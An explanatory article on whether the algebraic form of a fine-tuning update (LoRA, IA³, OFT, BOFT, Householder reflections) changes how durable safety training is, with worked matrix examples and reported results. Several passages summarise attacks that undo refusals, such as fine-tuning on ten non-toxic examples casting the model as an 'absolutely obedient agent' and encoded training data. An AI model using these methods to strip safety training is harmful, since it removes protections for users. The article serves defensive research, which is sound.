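# Does the algebraic form of a fine-tuning update affect how easily safety training is undone?

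## Background: fine-tuning, safety training and the two questions of form

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. Companies fine-tune large language models to answer medical questions, write code in a house style or follow instructions. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a later round can undo this safety training even when nobody intends it to. Each round changes the numbers stored in the model, and trainers can choose the algebraic form of the change, either adding something to the numbers or multiplying them by something. Few experiments have directly tested whether this choice affects how long safety training lasts, and multiplication has been tested least.

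### Weight matrices and updates

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, with one vector for each word or word fragment. Most of its computation repeats the operation y = Wx, where x is the input vector, y is the output vector, and W is a grid of stored numbers called a weight matrix. Each entry of W sets how strongly one number in x contributes to one number in y. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many safety experiments, has 32 layers with seven main weight matrices in each. Four belong to the attention part of the layer, which moves information between words, and three belong to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each word's vector separately. An attention matrix can have nearly 17 million entries.

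In fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. It searches for the change Δθ to the full set of weights θ that minimises −Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ), summed over the training examples. For a single weight matrix W, the update is ΔW, the new matrix minus the old, so the layer computes Wx + ΔWx instead of Wx. How much the update changes the layer's response to a prompt therefore depends on how ΔW acts on the vectors x that the prompt produces. An update may leave the response to medical questions unchanged but strongly change the response to requests for malware, or the reverse.

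Any fine-tuning method changes a weight matrix W by some difference ΔW. The form of the update is the rule that computes the new matrix from the trained parameters. Full fine-tuning trains every entry of W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin trained matrices to W, and OFT (orthogonal fine-tuning) multiplies W by a trained orthogonal matrix. The form limits which ΔW the optimiser can reach and influences which one it finds.

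### Singular values, norms and orthogonal matrices

The 2×2 matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches the vector (1, 0) to (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of W, and together they make up its spectrum. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The same definitions apply to larger matrices, which can turn vectors as well as stretch them. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) factors a matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ turns the incoming vector, Σ stretches it along the axes by the singular values, and U turns the result.

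A norm measures the size of a matrix as a single number. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3, and is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. Researchers often use the norm of ΔW to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a matrix.

An orthogonal matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying by R rotates or reflects vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) is an example: it turns the plane by a quarter turn. Multiplying W by it on the left gives RW, with rows (0, −1) and (3, 0). The singular values are still 3 and 1. But the vector (1, 0), which W sent to (3, 0), now goes to (0, 3), equally long and at right angles to the old output.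 The update ΔW = RW − W has a Frobenius norm of √20, about 4.47, which is more than the norm of W itself. Compare an additive update that merely raises the lower-right entry from 1 to 1.5. Its norm is 0.5, and it changes the spectrum. So a change can be large and keep every singular value, or small and keep only some of them. (A quarter turn is extreme, and serves here only because the arithmetic is easy.)

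The safety literature also uses "orthogonal" in a different sense, for methods that confine an ordinary additive update to directions at right angles to the vectors that harmful prompts produce. Zhang and colleagues multiply the LoRA product by a projector P that sends the vectors from a chosen set of harmful prompts to zero. In two dimensions, for example, a projector with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) discards the first coordinate and keeps the second. This matrix is not orthogonal, because it can shorten vectors, and the update is still additive.

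### Safety training, refusal and attack success rate

After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for instructions to build a weapon. Safety training then teaches it to refuse such requests. Developers train it on examples of refusals (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or, commonly, do both. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one set of refusal examples from about 10,000 harmful prompts and refusals written by GPT-4o. Safety training of this kind is itself fine-tuning, so it adds its own update ΔW to the weights, and that update also has an algebraic form.

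The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, or ASR. An experimenter puts a set H of harmful prompts to the model, and a judge, most often another language model, labels each answer safe or unsafe:

ASR = (number of prompts in H with an unsafe answer) / (number of prompts in H)

Refusal rate, by contrast, is the share of prompts that the model declines. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a dangerous question without giving any dangerous help. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models complied more often than they produced harmful text. Neither rate measures the severity of harmful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, after fine-tuning on a dataset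 of ordinary instructions called Dolly, produced threats and insults that the original model had not, although it still refused most harmful requests.

### How later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Harmful fine-tuning uses data that contain harmful answers; benign fine-tuning uses ordinary task data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made both a research subject with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories and measured the share that drew an answer GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 for harm. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The benign result surprised people more. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

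Training data with no overtly harmful content can still be designed to undo safety training. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained no toxic content but had the model adopt the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", and its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) lists similar later attacks, including one that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each training example looks innocuous.

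Newer models have the same problem. Guo and colleagues measured ASR on Qi and colleagues' HEx-PHI benchmark before and after full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples. ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model's ASR was still above 50% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety.

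These figures look far worse than those of 2023, but the training settings were also harsher. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20, while Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 128. Tests by Qi and colleagues had already shown that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally do more damage to safety. The Llama model in the 2026 experiment lost over 13 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the training also did some general harm.

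Results from other experiments with benign data differ sharply, even where the form of the update is the same. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured an ASR of 34% to 39% depending on the benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune the same model on GSM8K, and its share of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. When they fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on GSM8K, the share fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two teams used different harmful prompts, judges and training settings.

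Two tests can even disagree about whether fine-tuning made the same model safer. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was safer than the original on one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' benchmarks and less safe on another. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions replied to dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these harmless replies unsafe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which compares fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with the instruction-following models they started from, also reports systematic but uneven safety losses. The Qwen models scored an average of 20 points worse on excessive refusal, which ASR does not measure.

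If two laboratories can report ASRs some thirty points apart for the same model, dataset and form, then a low ASR for one form in one paper and a high ASR for another form in a different paper are weak evidence that the forms themselves differ. Useful evidence has to come from experiments that change only the form.

### Two questions about form

W₀ is a weight matrix before safety training, W₁ is the same matrix after it, and W₂ is the matrix after someone fine-tunes the model again. Safety training adds the update W₁ − W₀, and the later fine-tuning adds W₂ − W₁. These two updates can have different algebraic forms.

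The question about later fine-tuning is whether a developer who adapts a safe model by LoRA, or by rotation, removes less of its safety than one who trains every weight. Answering it means holding W₁ fixed and varying the rule that produces W₂. The question about installation is whether refusals last longer if the safety training multiplied the weights instead of adding to them. Answering that means varying the rule that produced W₁ and holding the later fine-tuning fixed. "Is orthogonal fine-tuning safer?" could mean either question, and answering one does not answer the other. For example, a form that does little damage when a hospital uses it to adapt a model might, if used for safety training, install refusals that full fine-tuning removes in a few dozen steps.

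Answering the installation question also requires testing models after further training, because a good score at release is little evidence of durability. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and both versions started at an ASR of 0%. After fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples, ASR was 85.7% for the model with the smaller safety set and 59.6% for the one with the larger set, compared with 75.4% for the model without extra safety training. That experiment varied the amount of safety data, whereas a test of form would match the data and the initial ASR, vary only the rule, and then apply identical later fine-tuning to each model.

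### Who chooses the form

A developer that fine-tunes its own model can choose the form of both the safety training and each later adaptation. Its main worry is that fine-tuning meant only to improve performance on a task will erode the model's safeguards, which *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls accidental tampering. If some form of later fine-tuning preserves refusal better with an acceptable loss of capability, the developer can adopt it.

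A provider that runs fine-tuning jobs for customers has nearly the same control over the method and much less over the data. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never gets the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the number of passes through the data was the only training setting they could change. The provider could require the same form of update for every job, but it could not assume good intentions, so a form that limits accidental damage would also have to handle deliberately harmful data. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned in a 2024 policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

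Anyone can download a model with open weights, so the original developer chooses how to install the safety training but has no say in later fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences which act during or after fine-tuning require central control, which nobody has over a downloaded model. A well-meaning user may choose a form of fine-tuning that does less damage to the safety training, but an attacker will try several forms and keep the most damaging. In their main tests, Hossain and colleagues imitated this by trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack, counting only attacks that lowered the model's score on a capability test by at most a tenth. All 21 models ended with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A safer form of later fine-tuning offers no protection against such an attacker, so only the form of the installed safety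 training could help.

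## How additive, multiplicative and butterfly updates are built

The forms are easiest to compare on a single matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, the size of the query matrices in Llama-3.1-8B's attention layers. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries of W, so the update ΔW starts at zero and can become any matrix of that size. This takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser keeps running statistics for every entry it trains. In *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, needed 52 GB of GPU memory, while LoRA needed 27 GB. LoRA and the multiplicative forms freeze W and train far fewer parameters.

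### Adding a thin product: LoRA

LoRA trains a matrix B with 4096 rows and r columns, and a matrix A with r rows and 4096 columns. In the notation of *AILoRA* (2025), the new weights are

W + (α/r)BA

where α is a fixed scaling factor. A reduces each input x to r numbers, and B spreads those r numbers over the 4096 outputs, so the update has rank r at most. With r = 8, a common choice, the two matrices hold 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 trained values, or 0.4% of the full matrix.

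Training has to begin from the original model, so BA must start at zero. Only one of the two matrices can start at zero, because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor, and if both were zero, neither would change. Usually, A starts with random numbers and B starts at zero. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) also considers the reverse and finds that in wide models the two choices lead to very different training dynamics. Both choices can reach the same set of matrices, so the form alone does not determine where training ends, even at a fixed rank and parameter budget.

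### Rescaling channels: IA³

The simplest multiplicative update rescales channels, which are the individual coordinates of the vectors inside the model. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced one such method, IA³, which trains a vector l with one number per channel and multiplies each output of a layer by its number. The paper gives the identity l ⊙ Wx = (l ⊙ W)x, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The rescaling therefore folds into the weights as diag(l)W, where diag(l) has l on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every entry of l starts at one, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A matrix with 4,096 rows needs 4,096 trained values.

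IA³ rescales only the keys and values, which are the outputs of two of the four attention matrices, and the intermediate vector inside the MLP. The MLP rescaling comes after a nonlinear step, so it folds into the next matrix and multiplies columns instead of rows. For an 11-billion-parameter model, the complete set of vectors took up 4.2 MB on disk.

Addition and multiplication can produce the same matrix. If W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), multiplying it by diag(l) with l = (1, 1.5) raises the lower-right entry from 1 to 1.5, as does adding 0.5 to that entry. Both updates change the singular values from 3 and 1 to 3 and 1.5. Multiplication is guaranteed to preserve the singular values only when the multiplying matrix is orthogonal, and diag(l) is orthogonal only when every entry of l is 1 or −1.

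### Rotating by a trained matrix: OFT

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced OFT for image generators in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*. They hypothesised that the angles between a layer's weight vectors are crucial to what the network has learned. OFT preserves those angles by multiplying all the vectors by one orthogonal matrix R.

An optimiser that adjusted the entries of R directly would almost always destroy its orthogonality. OFT instead trains a generator Q, which is skew-symmetric: Qᵀ = −Q. Its diagonal is zero, and each entry below the diagonal is minus its mirror image above. The entries above the diagonal can take any values. The Cayley transform then computes R:

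R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

Every skew-symmetric Q gives an orthogonal R. The transpose of R is (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q), so

RᵀR = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q)(I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

The two middle factors commute, and after swapping places each cancels with its inverse, which leaves I.

In two dimensions, Q has rows (0, −q) and (q, 0), with a single free number q, and R rotates the plane by 2 arctan(q). OFT starts at q = 0, where R is the identity. The rotation is about 11 degrees at q = 0.1 and 90 degrees at q = 1. A 180-degree rotation would require an infinite q. The Cayley transform also never produces a reflection, but Qiu and colleagues found that this limitation did not affect performance.

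An unrestricted R of width 4096 would need 4096 × 4095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free numbers, about half as many as full fine-tuning. OFT therefore usually builds R from small orthogonal blocks along the diagonal, each with its own generator, and fills the rest with zeros. A block of size b has b(b − 1)/2 free numbers, and a matrix of width d has d/b blocks, so the total is d(b − 1)/2. The library documented on Hugging Face's *OFT* page uses a default block size of 32, which gives the example matrix 128 blocks with 496 free numbers each, or 63,488 in total.

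This construction does not force the rotation to be small. Qiu and colleagues also proposed a variant, COFT, that limits how far the weights can move from their original values. Hugging Face leaves this limit off by default.

### Left-hand and right-hand multiplication

Papers place the orthogonal matrix R on different sides of the weight matrix W. Qiu and colleagues write a layer as z = Wᵀx, with its weight vectors as the columns of W, and replace W with RW. Zhao and colleagues write y = Wx and replace W with WR. Popov, Straupe and Saygin (2026) also use WR in *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes*, a study of optical hardware that uses LoRA and BOFT for comparison. The two forms are transposed versions of the same method, and since (RW)ᵀx = Wᵀ(Rᵀx), the orthogonal matrix acts on the layer's input in both.

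Moving R to the other side of W without transposing W would give a different method. In the earlier example, W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and R is a quarter turn. RW sends the vector (1, 0) to (0, 3). WR, which has rows (0, −3) and (1, 0), has the same singular values but sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). When layers are written as y = Wx, OFT as published replaces W with WR.

### Connecting all channels: BOFT

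With blocks of 32, channel 1 can mix with channels 2 to 32 but not with channel 33. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) saw no justification for this grouping, which depends only on how the channels are numbered. Their method, BOFT, introduced in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, multiplies several sparse orthogonal matrices that each group the channels differently.

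For example, with eight channels and blocks of two, the first factor rotates the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the second rotates 1–3, 2–4, 5–7 and 6–8, and the third rotates 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 4–8. After one factor, channel 1 holds a mixture of two original channels. After two factors it can hold a mixture of four, and after three, all eight. This pattern, known as a butterfly, comes from the Cooley–Tukey algorithm for the fast Fourier transform. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the product of the factors is still a valid R. All the generators start at zero, so every factor starts as the identity.

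Each factor has as many free numbers as one block-diagonal R, so m factors have ½(b − 1)dm. At width 4096 with b = 2, twelve factors connect every channel to every other, because 2¹² = 4096. They have ½ × 1 × 4096 × 12 = 24,576 free numbers, one angle for each of the 2,048 pairs in each factor. OFT with blocks of 32 has more than twice as many free numbers but leaves most pairs of channels unconnected. Larger butterfly blocks need fewer factors but many more free numbers. With b = 32, eight factors connect every channel to every other and have 507,904 free numbers.

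The butterfly connects all the channels but still cannot reach every rotation, because 24,576 free parameters cannot describe a set with over eight million dimensions. It does seem to use its parameters efficiently. When Liu and colleagues approximated a random orthogonal matrix of width 512, nine butterfly factors with b = 2 came closer than a single block-diagonal matrix with blocks of 16, even though by the formula the butterfly had 2,304 free parameters and the block-diagonal matrix had 3,840.

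But their language-model experiments used only two factors with b = 8. The product is still block-diagonal, with blocks of 16, so channel 1 never mixes with channel 17. Connecting all the channels in Llama-2-7B, one of the models they tested, would take ten factors at that block size. Zhao and colleagues also used two factors with b = 8 in their language comparisons. BOFT's benchmark scores in this setting are therefore weak evidence about what full mixing would do.

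### Orthogonal and low-rank together: Householder reflections

Low rank and orthogonality are compatible. Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, build the orthogonal matrix from reflections. For a vector u of length one, the Householder matrix H = I − 2uuᵀ reverses the part of an input that lies along u and leaves the rest alone. If u = (1, 0), for example, H sends (3, 4) to (−3, 4). Multiplying the weights by H gives

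WH = W − 2(Wu)uᵀ

The second term is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The update can therefore be written as rank-one LoRA with a scaling factor of one, where A is uᵀ and B is −2Wu. Unlike in LoRA, B is not trained freely, because W and u determine it.

A chain of r reflections produces an update of rank at most r. Yuan and colleagues write this update as WUΓUᵀ, where U holds the r vectors as columns and Γ is an r × r triangular matrix computed from them. Only the vectors need training, so there are rd trainable parameters, or 65,536 for r = 16 in the example matrix. A single reflection is never the identity, but two equal reflections cancel, so a chain of even length can start from the original weights.

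This overlap helps experiments separate the effects of rank and orthogonality. OFT differs from LoRA in both, so either could cause a difference in safety. Comparing Householder adaptation with LoRA at the same rank rules out rank as the cause, though Householder adaptation then trains only half as many values.

*Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* presents PSOFT, another method in the overlap. PSOFT applies an orthogonal transformation only within the principal subspace of W, the directions that W stretches most. It also trains vectors that gradually relax the orthogonality, so the final transformation need not be orthogonal.

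### What a parameter budget buys

The table gives the counts for the 4096 × 4096 matrix, along with the highest rank that each update can have.

| Form | New weights | Starting point | Trained values or free numbers | Highest rank of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | W + ΔW | ΔW = 0 | 16,777,216 | 4096 |
| LoRA, r = 8 | W + (α/r)BA | B = 0, A random | 65,536 | 8 |
| IA³ | diag(l)W | all entries of l = 1 | 4,096 | 4096 |
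| OFT, b = 32 | WR, R block-diagonal | all Q = 0 | 63,488 | 4096 |
| BOFT, b = 2, m = 12 | WR, R a product of 12 factors | all Q = 0 | 24,576 | 4096 |
| Householder, r = 16 | WH₁H₂…H₁₆ | equal pairs of reflections | 65,536 | 16 |
| Unrestricted orthogonal | WR | Q = 0 | 8,386,560 | 4096 |

LoRA at rank 8 and OFT with blocks of 32 differ by only about 3% in their number of trainable parameters. LoRA can change the response to inputs along at most eight independent directions, with no restriction on the form of that change, while OFT can change the response along all 4096 directions but only by rotating inputs within blocks. Matching parameter counts removes one source of unfairness from the comparison but not this difference.

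The number of trained values reported for OFT and BOFT can depend on how the software stores each block. Yuan and colleagues point out that it often stores a full b × b matrix P and computes the generator as ½(P − Pᵀ), because GPUs handle this more easily. This makes the count db for OFT and dbm for BOFT. In the example matrix, OFT would have 131,072 trained values instead of 63,488, and BOFT 98,304 instead of 24,576. The extra values don't expand what either method can do. Popov and colleagues report the counts from the software rather than the formula. For BOFT with b = 8 and m = 2 on DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, Liu and colleagues list 0.75 million trained values and Zhao and colleagues 1.41 million, probably in large part because of such differences in counting. Two papers that each match their budgets can therefore have matched different quantities.

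### The first training step

The form also affects the direction in which training sets off. Let G be the gradient of the training loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. By the chain rule, one small step of plain gradient descent from the starting points above gives

- full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG
- LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)²GAᵀA
- an unrestricted rotation: ΔW ≈ −cηW(WᵀG − GᵀW)

where c is a constant that depends on how the software stores the generator.

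Full fine-tuning follows the whole gradient, while LoRA follows only the part that passes through the r random directions in A. The rotation discards the symmetric part of WᵀG, which would stretch or shrink inputs, and multiplies the rest by W, so the original weights affect the size and direction of the change. The same batch of examples therefore pushes the three forms towards different matrices from the first step. Most trainers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each trained number separately, so the update also depends on which numbers are trained. Only experiments can show whether any of these differences spares the weights that produce refusals.

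### Drift from orthogonality

The inverse in the Cayley transform is expensive, because the software must compute it for every block at every training step and then differentiate through it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*, set out to reduce OFT's running time and memory use. Their faster version, OFTv2, replaces the inverse with the first few terms of a series:

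R = I + 2Q + 2Q² + 2Q³ + …

The full series equals the Cayley transform when the spectral norm of Q is below 1. A shortened series generally gives a matrix that is only approximately orthogonal. Hugging Face's library computes the exact transform by default, but Hugging Face recommends the shortened series for efficiency and warns that performance may be slightly worse.

Zhao and colleagues measured the error using the orthogonality defect of a matrix A, which is the spectral norm of AᵀA − I and is zero only if A is orthogonal. With a defect of 0.01, A can lengthen a vector by at most about half a percent. They examined 5,184 blocks from models they had fine-tuned with the standard OFTv2 code on three tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. At the default setting, the defects ranged from 0.00000013 to 0.014. The median was about 130 times larger on one task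 than on another because Q had grown to different sizes.

Computing more terms did not reliably reduce the defect, which was larger at order 5, the default, than at order 3 on all three tasks. At order 3 the code returns the exact R multiplied by I − Q³, and at order 5 it returns R multiplied by I − Q⁴. Because Q is skew-symmetric, the leading error from an odd power cancels in AᵀA, but the error from an even power does not. If Q has a norm of 0.16, the defect is about 0.0013 at order 5 and 0.00002 at order 3. Even the largest defect found at the default setting permits a stretch of less than 1%. That may not matter for a model's answers, but it would matter to anyone who expected the singular values to be exactly unchanged.

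Zhao and colleagues' method, RTOFT, drops the higher terms and trains W(I + S), where S is skew-symmetric. In the plane, a rotation moves the point (1, 0) around a circle. Multiplying by I + S instead moves it along the tangent, for instance to (1, 0.1), which is 0.5% too far from the centre. The departure from orthogonality is exactly the square of the spectral norm of S, a quantity they call the drift. The software measures the drift after every step. When the drift reaches 0.10, the software replaces I + S with the nearest orthogonal matrix, multiplies that into W, and resets S to zero. One setting needed 10 of these restorations, and an image-generation run needed 1,872 in 27,820 steps. A final restoration makes the finished transformation orthogonal up to rounding.

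Rounding can itself be a problem. When Zhao and colleagues multiplied 46 such corrections together, the result had a defect of 0.051 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, and 0.000015 in 32-bit arithmetic. Their software therefore does the restorations in at least 32-bit precision, even if the rest of the model uses 16 bits.

Keeping the transformation orthogonal during training preserved general capability better than making it orthogonal only at the end. Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.35 points on a measure of general capability when the software never restored orthogonality, compared with 2.53 points when it did so once per pass through the data. Projecting the transformation onto the nearest orthogonal matrix after training recovered only 0.24 of the 10.82-point difference.

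### Training time

Zhao and colleagues also timed the methods against LoRA, using DeBERTaV3-base (184 million parameters) on a single V100 GPU. The table shows times relative to LoRA's, which is set to 1.00. The whole-run times are averages over six GLUE tasks and include evaluation, while the other times cover only training steps.

| Method | Whole run | Step, 64 tokens | Step, 256 tokens | GPU memory |
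|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LoRA, r = 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.08 | – | – | 5.9 GB |
| OFTv2, b = 32 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.04 | 4.6 GB |
| BOFT, b = 8, m = 2 | 1.58 | 4.79 | 1.59 | 6.3 GB |
| Householder, r = 16 | 2.06 | – | – | 15.2 GB |
| RTOFT, b = 32 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 4.6 GB |

The overhead shrinks with longer texts, because constructing R takes the same time however much text passes through the layer. BOFT remains slow even with two factors, and a butterfly that connected all the channels would presumably be slower. On Qwen3.5-9B, OFTv2 took 25% longer than LoRA and RTOFT took 4% less time, while Householder adaptation ran out of memory. A provider that wanted every fine-tuning job to use block-diagonal rotations would thus add little or no training time. After training, none of these methods slows the model, because merging folds the trained numbers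 into W.

### Orthogonal matrices and orthogonal subspaces

Safety methods that are "orthogonal" in the other sense, such as Zhang and colleagues' projector, keep an additive update at right angles to a set of protected directions. Let the columns of V be the protected input directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The method replaces ΔW with ΔW(I − VVᵀ). For any protected direction v, (I − VVᵀ)v is zero, so the update does not change the layer's output for v.

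Suppose that (1, 0) is the protected direction for the same small W. An additive update with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) gives a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). This matrix still sends (1, 0) to (3, 0), but its singular values are about 3.26 and 1.84 instead of 3 and 1. Multiplying W on the right by a quarter turn keeps the singular values at 3 and 1 but sends (1, 0) to (0, 1).

If a model's refusals depend on how its layers respond to harmful prompts, confining the update to a subspace directly protects that response, provided the right directions are protected. Orthogonal multiplication alone does not protect it, but an update can be both orthogonal and confined to a subspace. For example, a Householder reflection with vector u leaves a protected direction v unchanged if u is perpendicular to v, because uᵀv = 0.

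## What the algebra guarantees and what it leaves open

Every multiplicative update is also an additive one, because multiplying W by R gives the same matrix as adding W(R − I):

WR = W + W(R − I)

Qiu and colleagues point out that OFT's multiplication by R can be rewritten as adding a term to W, and that this term has low rank whenever R − I does. The conversion also works in reverse. If W is square and invertible, adding any ΔW is the same as multiplying W on the right by I + W⁻¹ΔW. A finished weight matrix is therefore not inherently additive or multiplicative. The two forms differ in which matrices they can reach from W and in how training moves among them.

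### Reachable matrices

An orthogonal factor on the right can turn W into W′ exactly when W′W′ᵀ = WWᵀ. The condition is necessary because RRᵀ = I:

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

This condition is also sufficient. If the two products agree, W and W′ can both be factorised as UΣVᵀ with the same U and Σ, and an orthogonal matrix can always map one Vᵀ to the other.

For the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), WWᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Raising the lower-right entry of W to 1.5 changes that 1 to 2.25, so no rotation can produce the result, but a rank-one LoRA update can. LoRA's rank limit, in turn, rules out most rotations. Householder adaptation uses updates that both a rotation and LoRA can produce.

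Adding a second orthogonal factor, on the left of W, enlarges the set of matrices the update can reach. *HOFT* (2025) explains that two factors can reach every matrix with the same singular values as W, while one factor generally cannot. If the 4096 singular values of a 4096 × 4096 matrix are all different, the matrices that share them form a set of 16,773,120 dimensions. A single unrestricted rotation covers half of these, or 8,386,560.

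### What an orthogonal factor preserves

All the guarantees follow from the identity (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the squared lengths of the rows of W, and each remaining entry is the product of two rows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying W by R therefore preserves the lengths and angles. The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, so they also stay the same, as do the spectral norm, the Frobenius norm and the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one.

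Qiu and colleagues summarise the angles with the hyperspherical energy, which they compute by scaling every row to length one and adding up 1/distance over all ordered pairs of rows. OFT keeps this energy fixed, but keeping the spectrum fixed is not enough to do so. For example, multiplying the small matrix W on the left by a 45-degree rotation leaves its singular values at 3 and 1, but the angle between its two rows falls from 90 to about 37 degrees and the energy rises from 1.41 to 3.16. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) puts orthogonal factors on both sides of the weight matrix, giving up fixed energy on the grounds that it is too restrictive for pretraining.

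The guarantee for the angles holds in trained models. *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* compared the angles among eight weight vectors in one attention matrix of DeBERTaV3-base before and after fine-tuning. Strictly orthogonal training preserved the pattern of angles, and the relaxed version changed it slightly.

### A rotation that weakens a harm detector

None of these quantities describes how a layer responds to a particular input. Suppose that harmful requests produce the input (1, 0), that the first row of W detects them, and that a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the first output exceeds 2. The original output is 3, so the model refuses. Rotating by an angle θ gives

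WR = rows (3 cos θ, −3 sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ)

The detector's response to (1, 0) is now 3 cos θ, which falls below the threshold at about 48 degrees. At 60 degrees, the response is 1.5. The detector still has length 3, but it responds most strongly to (0.5, −0.87), and the model may refuse harmless requests that produce that input.

The update is also large. For a rotation R of the plane by an angle θ, (R − I)ᵀ(R − I) = 2I − R − Rᵀ = 4 sin²(θ/2) I, so the Frobenius norm of ΔW is 2 sin(θ/2) times that of W. At 60 degrees, ΔW has the same norm as W, although the rotation leaves every singular value of W unchanged. At 180 degrees, R is −I, and every output of the layer changes sign.

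Limiting the size of the rotation, as COFT does, guarantees a limit on how much responses can change. If R turns no input by more than θ, the response of a row w to an input x changes by at most 2 sin(θ/2) times the product of their lengths. For a 5-degree limit, the change is under 9% of that product. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of vectors are nearly at right angles, and a detector may depend on a small overlap. If the cosine between w and x is 0.05, a 5-degree turn can change it to −0.04, which reverses the sign of the response. An additive update with an equally tight limit on the change to each row would give the same protection, so the guarantee comes from the limit, not from orthogonality.

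### Forgetting with an almost unchanged spectrum

Ordinary full fine-tuning can change what a model does while barely changing the singular values of its weight matrices. Jin, Luan and colleagues (*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game where players combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalization. The Llama model's accuracy on this test peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rules kept improving. The singular values changed by no more than 0.005.

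Jin and colleagues then built hybrid models. Replacing the final Llama model's singular values with those from checkpoint 140 had a negligible effect. Replacing its singular vectors, the directions that the matrices stretch, with the earlier ones had a much larger effect, and restoring only the leading 768 recovered some of the lost accuracy. The Qwen model was less sensitive. The lost skill was arithmetic, not refusal, but the experiment shows that a stable spectrum does not always prevent forgetting.

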